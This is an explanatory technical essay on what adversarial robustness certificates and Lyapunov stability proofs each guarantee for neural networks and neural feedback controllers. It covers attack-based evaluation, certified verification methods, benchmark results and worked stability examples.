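# Adversarial robustness and Lyapunov stability: what each guarantee certifies

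## The two guarantees and the questions they answer

Adversarial robustness and Lyapunov stability are mathematical guarantees about how a system responds to a small change. A trained model, such as an image classifier, is adversarially robust if its output keeps the same label, or changes only a little, when someone alters the input within a stated limit. A feedback system, such as a drone and its flight software, is Lyapunov stable if it stays near an operating point after starting close enough to it. Asymptotic stability, a stronger form, also requires the system to return to that point. Aleksandr Lyapunov laid out stability theory in his 1892 doctoral thesis, while the study of adversarial inputs to deep networks dates from the 2010s. The two subjects overlap because engineers now put neural networks inside feedback systems, and a safety argument for such a system may rest on either guarantee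 or both.

### A classifier and a small change to its input

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as an image written as a list of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed set. Most classifiers compute a score for each label and return the highest-scoring label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on provably robust networks, credits two groups with discovering that classifiers can be fooled by altered inputs. Battista Biggio, a co-author of the tutorial, showed with co-workers that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks by solving a minimisation problem. Christian Szegedy and co-workers independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples.

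A linear classifier with two labels shows why a small perturbation can change the label. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, the score is a weighted sum of them, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who shifts each pixel by 0.01, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative, adds 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 to the score. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move the score by about 0.01. An image whose score is 0.5 from the decision boundary will therefore keep its label under practically any random noise of that size, but the attack can change it. As Brau and colleagues observe, adversarial perturbations take fairly little computation to find and rarely occur by chance, so tests with ordinary noise reveal little about them.

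The guarantee has to cover every permitted change at once. A classifier f is ε-robust at the input x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. The attack in the example has size 0.01 if the norm is the largest change to any one pixel, and size 1 if the norm is ordinary Euclidean length. The claim that a model is "robust to 0.1" is therefore incomplete unless it names the norm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the norm and the radius part of the specification. The norm, the radius and the point of entry together form the threat model, which is the stated set of perturbations that an adversary may apply.

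The formula compares the model's predictions with each other, not with the true label. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, separates three properties that researchers often confuse. Prediction-change robustness, which the formula expresses, requires the new prediction to match the old one. The corrupted-instance version requires the new prediction to match the true label of the original input. The error-region version requires it to match the true label of the altered input, which may itself have changed (enough extra ink turns a 3 into an 8). So a classifier that confidently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign can hold a valid certificate at that image, and the certificate then guarantees that the mistake persists throughout the neighbourhood.

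Many models return numbers instead of labels, and a policy that outputs a steering angle is one of them. Exact equality is too much to ask there, so the guarantee becomes a bound on how far the output may move. The usual tool is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L ‖x′ − x‖ for all x and x′.

If the Lipschitz constant L is 2, an input change of size 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.2. A classifier's scores can satisfy such a bound, but its label cannot, because the label changes abruptly at the decision boundary. If no permitted perturbation can close the gap between the highest score and the others, the label will not change. Every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention has a finite Lipschitz constant, so only the constant's value is informative.

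### A policy in a closed loop

Unlike adversarial robustness, Lyapunov stability concerns a system that changes over time. A physical system, called the plant, has a state x(t) at step t. For a drone, the state is its position, tilt and velocities. A policy maps the state to an action u(t), and the state and action together determine the next state. The policy then uses that next state to compute the next action, so plant and policy form a closed loop, which can be written as a single rule x(t+1) = g(x(t)). An equilibrium is a state that this rule leaves unchanged. By convention, one shifts the coordinates so that the equilibrium is at zero.

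Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, give the definition in the form that suits digital controllers. The equilibrium is stable if

for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that ‖x(0)‖ < δ implies ‖x(t)‖ < ε for all t ≥ 0.

The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if it is stable and one can choose δ so that x(t) converges to zero. Convergence alone does not guarantee stability. In some systems, every trajectory converges to the equilibrium, but some trajectories that begin arbitrarily close to it first travel a fixed distance away.

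The letter ε means different things in the two formulas. In the robustness formula, ε bounds the size of the attack and is fixed in advance. In the stability formula, ε bounds the resulting deviation, while δ bounds the initial displacement, so δ is the counterpart of a certified radius. Robustness can hold at ε = 0.01 and fail at ε = 0.1, so a robustness claim has to specify ε. Stability requires a suitable δ for every ε > 0, however small, but doesn't specify how large δ is.

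An asymptotically stable system can move far from its equilibrium before returning. For example, suppose a loop has two state variables and each step sends (a, b) to (0.5a + 100b, 0.5b). A linear system like this is asymptotically stable exactly when all its eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in absolute value, and here both equal 0.5. If the loop starts at (0, 1), one unit from the equilibrium, it is about 100 units away after a single step, although it eventually converges back. To keep the state within ε of the equilibrium, δ has to be about a hundredth of ε.

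### A plant with one number

A much simpler loop makes the remaining ideas concrete. Let the state be a single number, with

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t).

Without control, u(t) = 0 and any deviation grows by a fifth at every step. A state of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.44, and after fifty steps about 9,100. Now add the policy u = −k x, which pushes against the deviation in proportion to its size. Substitution gives

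x(t+1) = (1.2 − k) x(t), and hence x(t) = (1.2 − k)^t x(0).

The powers of 1.2 − k shrink to zero exactly when |1.2 − k| < 1, which means 0.2 < k < 2.2. With k = 1, the state runs 1, 0.2, 0.04. With k = 2, it overshoots zero at each step but still settles, running 1, −0.8, 0.64. With k = 2.5, each overshoot is larger than the error it corrects, so the state grows, as in 1, −1.3, 1.69. With k below 0.2, the feedback is too weak to stop the state from growing. At k = 0.2 and k = 2.2, the state keeps its size forever, so the equilibrium is stable but not asymptotically stable.

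Few real feedback loops have a solution that can be written down, but Lyapunov found a way to prove stability without one. His method uses a function V of the state that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreases at each step. This Lyapunov function behaves like the energy of a pendulum with friction. In the example, V(x) = x² works because each step multiplies it by (1.2 − k)², which is below 1 for every k in the stable range. At k = 1, each step reduces V by 96 per cent.

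The proof that such a function implies stability starts with the set of states where V is at most some value c. Since V never rises along a trajectory, a trajectory that starts in this set cannot leave it, so the set is called invariant. For any ε, we can choose c small enough that the set fits inside the ball of radius ε, and then δ small enough that the ball of radius δ fits inside the set. A trajectory that starts within δ therefore starts in the invariant set and stays within ε. If V falls strictly at every step, a further argument shows that V can only settle at zero, which gives convergence.

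For the linear loop this works from any starting point, but real actuators have limits. Suppose k = 1 and the motor can deliver no action larger than 1 in either direction. From x = 4 the loop still recovers, slowly at first: 3.8, 3.56, 3.27. From x = 6 the state keeps growing: 6.2, 6.44, 6.73. The threshold is 5, where the plant's own growth of 0.2 × 5 exactly cancels the strongest available push. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) defines the region of attraction as the set of initial states from which trajectories converge to the equilibrium. Here it is the interval between −5 and 5. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable with or without the motor limit, so an engineer needs the region of attraction to know that the loop will not recover from a gust that pushes the state to 6.

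### Six questions for any guarantee

*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory on machines that act in the physical world, calls for every stability claim to come with its domain, its assumptions and its notion of convergence. Robustness claims should come with the same information. Six questions cover most of what matters, and the table answers them for the two definitions above.

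| Question | Adversarial robustness at x | Lyapunov stability of an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| What object does the guarantee cover? | One function, at one input | A closed loop, near one equilibrium |
| What does the perturbation change? | The input values | The starting state |
| Where does it enter? | At the model's input | At the plant, at time zero |
| How long does it last? | One evaluation of the function | One instant, with nothing afterwards |
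| What is the conclusion? | The label stays the same, or the output moves within a tolerance | The state stays within ε for all time; in the asymptotic form it also converges |
| What are the assumptions? | The perturbation respects the stated norm and size; the deployed model is the one analysed | The plant model is exact, the equilibrium exists, and no disturbance or sensor error acts on the loop |

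A robustness certificate covers a single input, so when a camera sends a classifier thirty frames a second, a certificate for one frame does not carry over to the next. Lyapunov stability covers all later steps, because feedback in the closed loop passes on the effects of a push at time zero. However, the definition allows only that one push, so it does not cover persistent disturbances, such as a sensor that reads 0.1 too high at every step or wind that keeps blowing. Input-to-state stability, a stronger property, addresses these cases.

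The assumption that an equilibrium exists can fail when a neural network supplies the policy. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* that a network's bias terms, the constants it adds in each layer, can shift the equilibrium or remove it. The one-number plant shows both effects when the policy has a constant offset, u = −k x + 0.1. With k = 1, the loop settles at 0.125 instead of zero. With k = 0.2, the state climbs by 0.1 at every step, so there is no equilibrium. Wang and colleagues therefore compare pairs of trajectories with each other, so that the analysis needs no fixed reference point.

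Neither conclusion in the table guarantees safety. A stable label can be wrong. A robot's motion can also be asymptotically stable and still take it into an obstacle before it reaches its target, as *Physical AI* points out.

### The case for a single guarantee

Several researchers nevertheless see the two guarantees as one idea. *LyaNet* (Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue, 2022) uses a Lyapunov condition to train classifiers whose internal state evolves under a differential equation. The paper says that robust control guarantees that a system remains stable under perturbations, and that this is "the same kind of guarantee" that adversarially robust machine learning studies. The comparison is closer than the table suggests, because robust control requires more than the bare definition of stability. Stability and performance must persist across a specified family of plants and disturbances.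 This family, the uncertainty set, has the same role as a threat model, since both specify what may go wrong and the proof must hold for every case they include.

Another route to the same view is to treat the layers of an ordinary network as a chain of dynamical systems. Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff began with a deliberately weak adversary, who may only add the same constant to every entry of the input, in *Connecting Lyapunov Control Theory to Adversarial Attacks* (2019). They allowed general perturbations of bounded Euclidean size in a fuller treatment, *Robust Design of Deep Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2019). They prove that the distance between two outputs is at most a constant times the distance between the corresponding inputs. They call this stability in the Lyapunov sense, and control theory has a long tradition of such input-output bounds. In their analogy, however,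 the "state" of a layer is its weights and biases, and "time" is the sequence of training steps. They then set training aside to study the finished input-output map, so the result does not show convergence over time.

The field's vocabulary makes the two guarantees easy to conflate. In *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*, Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025) describe adversarial examples as instabilities and call a network stable if it has a Lipschitz constant. They then discuss Lyapunov stability in a separate section, as a different notion with different uses.

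Adversarial robustness and Lyapunov stability are both worst-case guarantees, so the conclusion must hold for every perturbation in the permitted set, not just on average. Both also require a map to vary little near a point. For the classifier, the map runs from input to label. For the closed loop, it runs from the starting state to the entire trajectory, and Lyapunov stability is equivalent to continuity of this map at the equilibrium if the distance between trajectories is their largest gap over time. The two fields also both use the Lipschitz constant of a network, which can certify a classifier. Wang and colleagues describe analyses that summarise the network in a loop by this constant and combine it with a bound on how strongly the plant amplifies signals.

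The first doubts concern the phrase "over time". A feed-forward network applies a fixed number of layers and stops, while a closed loop applies its rule indefinitely. If one step stretches distances by at most a factor L, then t steps stretch them by at most L^t. At L = 1.2, this bound is about 6 after ten steps, but after a thousand it is too large to be useful. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues also note that a network's designer can reshape its whole internal state through training, whereas a Segway's designer controls only the motor and has to accept the physics of the rest.

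Liu distinguishes stability from robustness more firmly. The two are closely related but "play distinct roles", because stability concerns a system's internal dynamics and robustness concerns how sensitive its output is to its input. In Liu's account, stability often helps robustness, but a stable model may still be vulnerable to a carefully structured attack. The disagreement is partly about words, since the works above use "stability" for at least three properties. But whether the two guarantees are equivalent is a question with a definite answer. If they were, a policy that reacts little to a change in its input would keep its plant under control, and a loop that always returns to its equilibrium would tolerate an attack on its sensors.

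## Measuring the adversarial robustness of a learned model

Before asking whether a network that reacts little to its input will keep a plant under control, one has to measure how little it reacts. Evaluators first set the threat model, then attack the network within it, then try to prove that no attack can succeed, and finally report both results. A successful attack shows that the network is not robust at a given input, and a proof shows that it is, but for some inputs the evaluator finds neither.

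Over a whole test set the answers add up to a percentage. Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy as the probability that the model labels an input correctly and keeps that label under every permitted perturbation. Attacks can only overestimate this number, because a search may miss a perturbation that exists. Proofs can only underestimate it, because a proof may fail on an input that is in fact robust. *LiST* (2026), a paper on training networks with a limited Lipschitz constant, puts the three quantities in a row:

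certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

### Fixing the threat model

Most published figures follow a few conventions. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker can usually change each number by up to 8/255, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. For ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, the usual limit is 4/255. The attacker normally knows the network's weights (white-box access) and edits the pixels after the camera has recorded them.

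A limit on Euclidean length permits a very different set of changes from a limit on each value. If every number in a CIFAR-10 image moves by 8/255, the total change has Euclidean length 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. Many certificates cover a Euclidean radius of only 36/255, or about 0.14. An attacker can put all of that change into a single colour value, but spreading it evenly over the image moves each value by about 0.65/255, less than one brightness step. A network with 80 per cent certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 may therefore have passed a much easier test than a network with 40 per cent at a per-value limit of 8/255.

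### Attacking the model

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss, a number that grows as the network's scores favour the correct label less. The gradient of the loss shows, for each number in the image, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, write one step of the attack as

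x_{j+1} = Π( x_j + α · sign(∇L(x_j)) ).

The attack computes the gradient at the current image x_j, keeps only the signs, and moves every number by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss, even though the method is called projected gradient descent. The projection Π then returns any number outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. For CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues use a limit of 8/255, a step of 2/255 and ten steps. A colour value that starts at 100/255 and whose gradient stays positive moves to 102/255, 104/255, 106/255 and 108/255, then stays there because the projection undoes every further step. If the gradient's sign flips as the rest of the image changes, the value comes back down.

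This is more than enough to defeat an ordinary network. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, includes one undefended network for comparison. That network correctly labels 94.78 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images, but 0.0 per cent under attack at 8/255. Adversarial training, the most successful defence so far, attacks the training images with PGD and trains the network to label the attacked images correctly.

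Surviving PGD is weak evidence of robustness because PGD is a local search. Suppose a classifier takes a single number, the original input is 0, and the attacker may change it to anything between −0.1 and 0.1. The correct label leads by a constant margin everywhere except between 0.07 and 0.08, where the classifier picks the wrong label. The gradient at 0 is zero, so PGD never moves, and the evaluator records a success for the defence. Random starting points help because one in twenty falls in the region where the classifier is wrong, but they would help very little if that region were equally narrow in each of 3,072 dimensions.

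A network that withstands ten steps of PGD may fall to a hundred steps, a thousand restarts, or a different attack. Such weaknesses are easy to build in on purpose. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark, SoundnessBench, whose designers hid adversarial inputs where PGD has trouble finding them.

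### When the gradient misleads the attack

Some defences make this problem worse. If a defence rounds its inputs, adds random noise or flattens small internal signals, the gradient becomes zero, erratic or misleading. PGD then fails to find adversarial examples that still exist. This is called gradient masking, and evaluators have several ways to detect it.

One easy check compares attackers with different amounts of knowledge. An attacker who knows the weights can do anything that one who sees only the outputs can do, so a well-run white-box attack should never be weaker than a black-box attack. If it is, the gradients it uses are probably misleading. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing framework, includes this comparison, with a warning threshold of 0.15 for the gap. Another check is to run an attack with no size limit. Such an attack can replace the whole image, so accuracy should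 drop to zero.

Some attacks avoid the problem by searching without gradients. Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack. On RobustBench, a 2020 defence called k-winners-take-all had 18.50 per cent accuracy after the standard tests. Thirty restarts of Square Attack, together with a variant of PGD, reduced that to 7.40 per cent.

A transfer attack computes a perturbation on one network and applies it to another. The accuracy of SODEF, a defence built on Lyapunov-stable equilibria, fell from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent under perturbations computed on its underlying network. An adaptive attack is designed for a specific defence. MeanSparse, for example, suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, which leaves flat regions with no useful gradient. An attacker can run the defence unchanged and substitute a smooth approximation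 only when computing gradients, which lowered MeanSparse's accuracy from 75.28 to 73.10 per cent.

Evaluators run a standard suite of attacks, AutoAttack, to make results comparable. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack. RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every entry, flags results that may be unreliable, and lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. It excludes defences that rely on randomness or on an optimisation loop at run time because, as Huang and colleagues explain, adaptive attacks frequently break them. A model's rank can depend on which accuracy is used. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model on its AutoAttack score of 75.28 per cent, but RobustBench ranks it second based on an adaptive attack.

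### Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant

A certificate must hold even against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The kind that takes the least computation uses only the network's scores and a Lipschitz constant. Suppose the highest score exceeds the runner-up by 2.0, and the difference between the two has a Lipschitz constant of 4. A perturbation of size r can then reduce the difference by at most 4r, so the runner-up cannot overtake the highest score while r is below 2.0 / 4 = 0.5. The evaluator repeats the calculation for every other label and keeps the smallest radius.

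The Lipschitz constant must be that of the difference between the two scores. Papers often give the constant L of the whole score vector instead. In the Euclidean norm, the difference can change √2 times as fast as the vector, because one score may rise while the other falls. Brau and colleagues therefore divide the difference by √2 L. If L is 4, the radius shrinks to 2.0 / 5.66, or about 0.35.

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for all networks. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid upper bound, but often a loose one. For example, if one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse, each has a constant of 2 and the product is 4. Together the two layers leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Using 4 instead of 1 makes the certified radius a quarter as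 large.

Designers avoid this problem by building the network from layers whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Orthogonal matrices are a common choice because they rotate or reflect a vector without stretching it. Computing a certificate then takes one ordinary run of the network. Training still has to widen the margins, because a network with a constant of 1 and tiny margins yields correct certificates that cover only perturbations too small to be useful.

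### Bounding every output in a box

Bound propagation passes a whole set of inputs through the network at once. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses the function ReLU(2x − 1) + 3 as a toy example. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then 2x lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and 2x − 1 between −0.2 and 0.2. ReLU turns that range into 0 to 0.2, so after adding 3, every x in the original range must give an output between 3 and 3.2.

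These bounds are exact, but interval arithmetic gives looser bounds when the same input affects the output by more than one route. For example, if we subtract 2x from the function, interval arithmetic subtracts the range 0.8 to 1.2 from the range 3 to 3.2 and returns 1.8 to 2.4, while the true range is 2 to 2.2. The result is too wide because it is calculated as if x could be 0.4 in one place and 0.6 in the other.

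The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN avoids much of this loss by expressing its bounds in terms of x. For z = 2x − 1 between −0.2 and 0.2, the line 0.5z + 0.1 never falls below ReLU(z), and a line αz with α between 0 and 1 never rises above it. The upper line shows that the whole expression is at most 2.6 − x, which cannot exceed 2.2. The lower line with α = 1 shows that it is at least 2. Both bounds match the true range.

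With α = 0 the lower bound would have been 1.8 again, so the verifier tunes α to tighten the result. It can also split the interval at 0.5. ReLU(z) is exactly 0 from 0.4 to 0.5, where z is never positive, and exactly z from 0.5 to 0.6. The function is a straight line on each half, so the bounds become exact. Branch-and-bound repeats this splitting until every piece passes or some piece yields a counterexample.

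For a classifier, the verifier bounds the correct label's score minus a rival's score over the whole box of permitted images. A positive lower bound for every rival proves robustness. In the usual order that Li and colleagues describe, PGD runs first, because finding a counterexample ends the verification. The verifier then computes bounds in a single pass, followed by branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into pieces, until the time runs out. It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and the general problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The same verifier can check Lyapunov conditions over a box of states instead of a box of images.

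### Voting under noise

Randomized smoothing replaces the base network with a smoothed classifier that can be certified. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise to each, runs the base network on all of them, and returns the most common label. A small change to the image changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the share of copies given each label cannot change abruptly, however erratic the base network is.

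Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out the resulting radius in 2019. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and suppose the top label wins each vote with probability at least p, where p exceeds one half. After a shift of Euclidean length r, the label still wins with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above one half as long as r < σ Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the certified radius about 0.64.

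The evaluator does not know p exactly and so estimates a lower bound from a sample of noisy copies. If about 930 of 1,000 copies receive the same label, p is at least 0.9 with 99.9 per cent confidence. The procedure may therefore issue a false radius for up to one image in a thousand. The sample size also limits the radius. If all 1,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p at that confidence level is only 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.2. With 100,000 copies, all given the same label, the radius rises to about 1.9.

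More noise allows a larger radius, but the base network then has to recognise badly degraded images. Passing the images through a denoiser first helps. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), diffusion models, which many image generators use, have given the best results as denoisers. The paper improves on those results by training the base network to handle the errors the denoiser introduces.

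The sampling takes a lot of computation, which limits the tests researchers run. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses 100,000 samples on an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer for robots and cameras, and 10,000 on a Raspberry Pi. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) certifies only 250 ImageNet images. With so few images, chance alone can shift a percentage by up to six points either way.

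### Where the figures stand

The table collects leading results. The accuracies under attack come from RobustBench, whose newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024. The certified figures at 8/255 and 2/255 come from Ladner and colleagues. The certified Euclidean figures come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which describes networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and up to two billion parameters. A dash means the source gives no figure.

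| Data and limit | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 93.68% | 73.71% | – |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 75.22% | 42.66% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 57.19% | – | 35.49% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 per value | 83.54% | – | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 36/255 | 92.7% | – | 81.7% |
| ImageNet, Euclidean 36/255 | 57.0% | – | 41.2% |
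| ImageNet, Euclidean 1 | 41.0% | – | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack with perturbations of up to 8/255 has risen from 44.04 per cent for an influential adversarially trained network from 2018 to 71.07 per cent for the best entry from 2023. Larger networks and synthetic training images account for much of the gain, and the current leader trained on 300 million extra images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites evidence that accuracy under this approach levels off near 90 per cent, partly because some of the attacked images also fool people.

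The 73.71 and 35.49 per cent in the table belong to different networks, so the gap between them does not measure uncertainty about either one. For a single network, the lower bound from verification and the upper bound from attacks can be close. RobustBench lists a small network from 2020 with 32.24 per cent provable accuracy and 32.64 per cent accuracy under attack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a point. The gap can widen when the verifier runs out of time. For the network with 35.49 per cent, alpha-beta-CROWN reached its limit of 1,000 seconds on 1.34 per cent of the images, so the true figure is at most 36.83 per cent. On a wider network at 2/255, it timed out on 14.33 per cent of the images, so the certified accuracy is 60.28 per cent but the true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61 per cent.

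Making a model robust also lowers its ordinary accuracy. Bunzel compared 184 defended models with undefended networks. On average, the defended models lost 7.6 percentage points of accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images at the 8/255 limit, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages are approximate because, for about half of the defended models, Bunzel had to use an undefended network with a related architecture instead of the same one.

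The annual verification competition tests the provers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams, and the 2026 results list thirteen tools. Alpha-beta-CROWN won in 2026, solving 3,164 problems on the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, whose developers had an AI model write the program, came second with 3,108.

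A proof can be wrong if the program that produces it is faulty. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a required counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955 such answers, fourth-placed NeuralSAT gave 94, and the winner gave one. The organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. They usually have no independent way of knowing the correct answer, so they tend to detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

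Rounding adds a smaller uncertainty, because many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic while the deployed network rounds at every operation. An input very close to the decision boundary can be a counterexample on one computer but not on another. The competition runs every counterexample through one fixed software version, which makes the verdict reproducible but doesn't guarantee that it holds on every machine.

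### Text, images and robot policies

A ball of permitted perturbations suits inputs made of continuous numbers, but no sentence lies at a distance of 0.01 from another. For text, one can instead measure distance between embeddings, the vectors that language models use to represent text. The safeNLP benchmark in the 2026 competition does this for medical queries and for questions about whether a chatbot is human. Its designers generated paraphrases of each sentence and drew the smallest box around their embeddings. The verifier has to prove that a small classifier, with one hidden layer of 128 units, gives the same label throughout the box. This proof does not cover the language model that computes the embeddings, and a paraphrase that was not generated can have an embedding outside the box.

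Certifying the language model itself is much harder. Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, which rules out margin certificates. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers, and the attacker may change each colour value by at most 1/255.

When a model takes both an image and a text, an evaluator can perturb only the image, within the ball, and leave the text unchanged. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) attacks two such models, LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, in this way. The attack succeeds if the answer differs significantly from the expected one, so the evaluator has to decide which differences between two paragraphs are significant.

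For a robot policy that turns a camera image and a written instruction into movements, a tolerance on the output is simple to state because the output is numerical. It is harder to specify which image changes the policy should tolerate, because almost every pixel can change when the robot moves, often by far more than 8/255. The competition's MetaRoom benchmark does treat camera motion as the perturbation, but its examples are shifts of about a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of 0.00025 degrees.

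### Beyond the tested images

Each certificate covers one input, so certified accuracy on a test set does not certify the model's prediction on a new image. A system can compute a margin certificate for every new input, but branch-and-bound with a limit of 1,000 seconds is too slow to certify images as a camera captures them.

Even a newly computed certificate covers only its own threat model. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* notes that leading models remain vulnerable to rotations and translations, which change many pixels by large amounts but leave the object recognisable. *Auto-ART* tests each model under several norms for a similar reason, since a model that does well under one norm can fail under another.

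A certificate can also hold for a wrong label, as with the misread stop sign. Certified accuracy does not count such cases as successes on a test set, but in operation the correct labels are not available. Robust training does not remove this problem either. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study of adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, argues that a robust network need not categorize images the way people do.

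For a policy, the analysis also covers only the action. Suppose an evaluator proves that no permitted change to a camera image can move a steering command by more than 0.05. That result covers one image and one command. The calculation doesn't include the plant, so it doesn't show whether errors of up to 0.05 die out or build up over time.

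## Proving that a loop with a neural network is stable

A stability proof has to cover the plant and the policy together, because the plant affects whether errors in a steering command die out or build up. The proof is about the closed-loop rule x(t+1) = g(x(t)), where g combines the plant's equations, the neural network and the actuator limits.

To prove stability, an engineer writes down the plant model, fixes the equilibrium, and proposes a Lyapunov function V. The engineer then verifies that V decreases over a region, finds the largest level set that trajectories cannot leave, and reports that set as the certified region. A level set consists of all states where V is below some value ρ. The certified region lies inside the region of attraction but may be much smaller, because states outside it may also converge even though the proof does not cover them.

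### The procedure on the one-number plant

Take the one-number plant again, with k = 1 and a motor that delivers at most 1 in either direction. The plant model is x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t), and the action u is −x, cut off at −1 and 1. Together they give

g(x) = 0.2x for x between −1 and 1,

g(x) = 1.2x − 1 for x above 1, and g(x) = 1.2x + 1 for x below −1.

Zero is an equilibrium because g(0) = 0. With V(x) = x², V decreases wherever g(x) is closer to zero than x is. Between −1 and 1, g(x) = 0.2x, so V decreases everywhere except at zero. Above 1, g(x) = 1.2x − 1, which is smaller than x exactly when x is below 5. The same argument applies to negative x by symmetry, so V decreases at every nonzero state between −5 and 5.

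The level set V < 25 is that same interval, so every trajectory that starts in it converges to zero. Since the loop never returns to zero from 5 or beyond, the certified region is the whole region of attraction, which rarely happens in larger systems.

Verification software usually proves a stronger condition, V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), which requires V to fall by at least a fraction κ at every step. This condition gives exponential convergence but holds on a smaller region, because V hardly falls when the state is close to 5. From 4.95, for example, the state moves only to 4.94. With κ = 0.01 the condition holds up to about 4.88, and with κ = 0.1 up to about 3.98.

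### Fixing the equilibrium and choosing V

An ordinary neural policy rarely outputs exactly the action that holds the plant at its goal. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, build the right action into the policy. If φ is the network, x* the goal state and u* the action that holds the plant there, the policy is

u = clamp( φ(x) − φ(x*) + u* ),

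where the clamp cuts the action off at the actuator limits. At the goal the two network terms cancel and leave u*. The same correction would remove the offset of 0.1 that moved the one-number loop's equilibrium to 0.125.

Without this step, a certificate may describe a state that is not an equilibrium. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports this fault in the released code of two earlier methods. One policy, for a path-following vehicle, always outputs zero at the goal, although staying on the path requires a nonzero steering action. Another policy, for a mass that a motor pushes along a line, outputs 0.3733 at the goal instead of zero, so the mass accelerates away from the point where it should rest.

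For V, Yang and colleagues use either a quadratic function, like x² above, or a second neural network φ_V in the form

V(x) = |φ_V(x) − φ_V(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁.

Here ε is a small positive number, I is the identity matrix, and training adjusts φ_V and the matrix R. For any φ_V and R, V is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, so we only need to prove that V decreases.

### Checking only inside the level set

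The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN works on box-shaped regions, but the level sets of a neural V can have almost any shape. Earlier methods therefore required V to decrease throughout a box, then took the largest level set that fitted inside it.

This requirement is too strict. On a box from −10 to 10, the one-number loop fails the test, because from 6 the state moves to 6.2 and V rises from 36 to 38.44. To make the loop pass, an engineer would have to shrink the box until it fit inside the region of attraction, but the proof should establish the size of that region.

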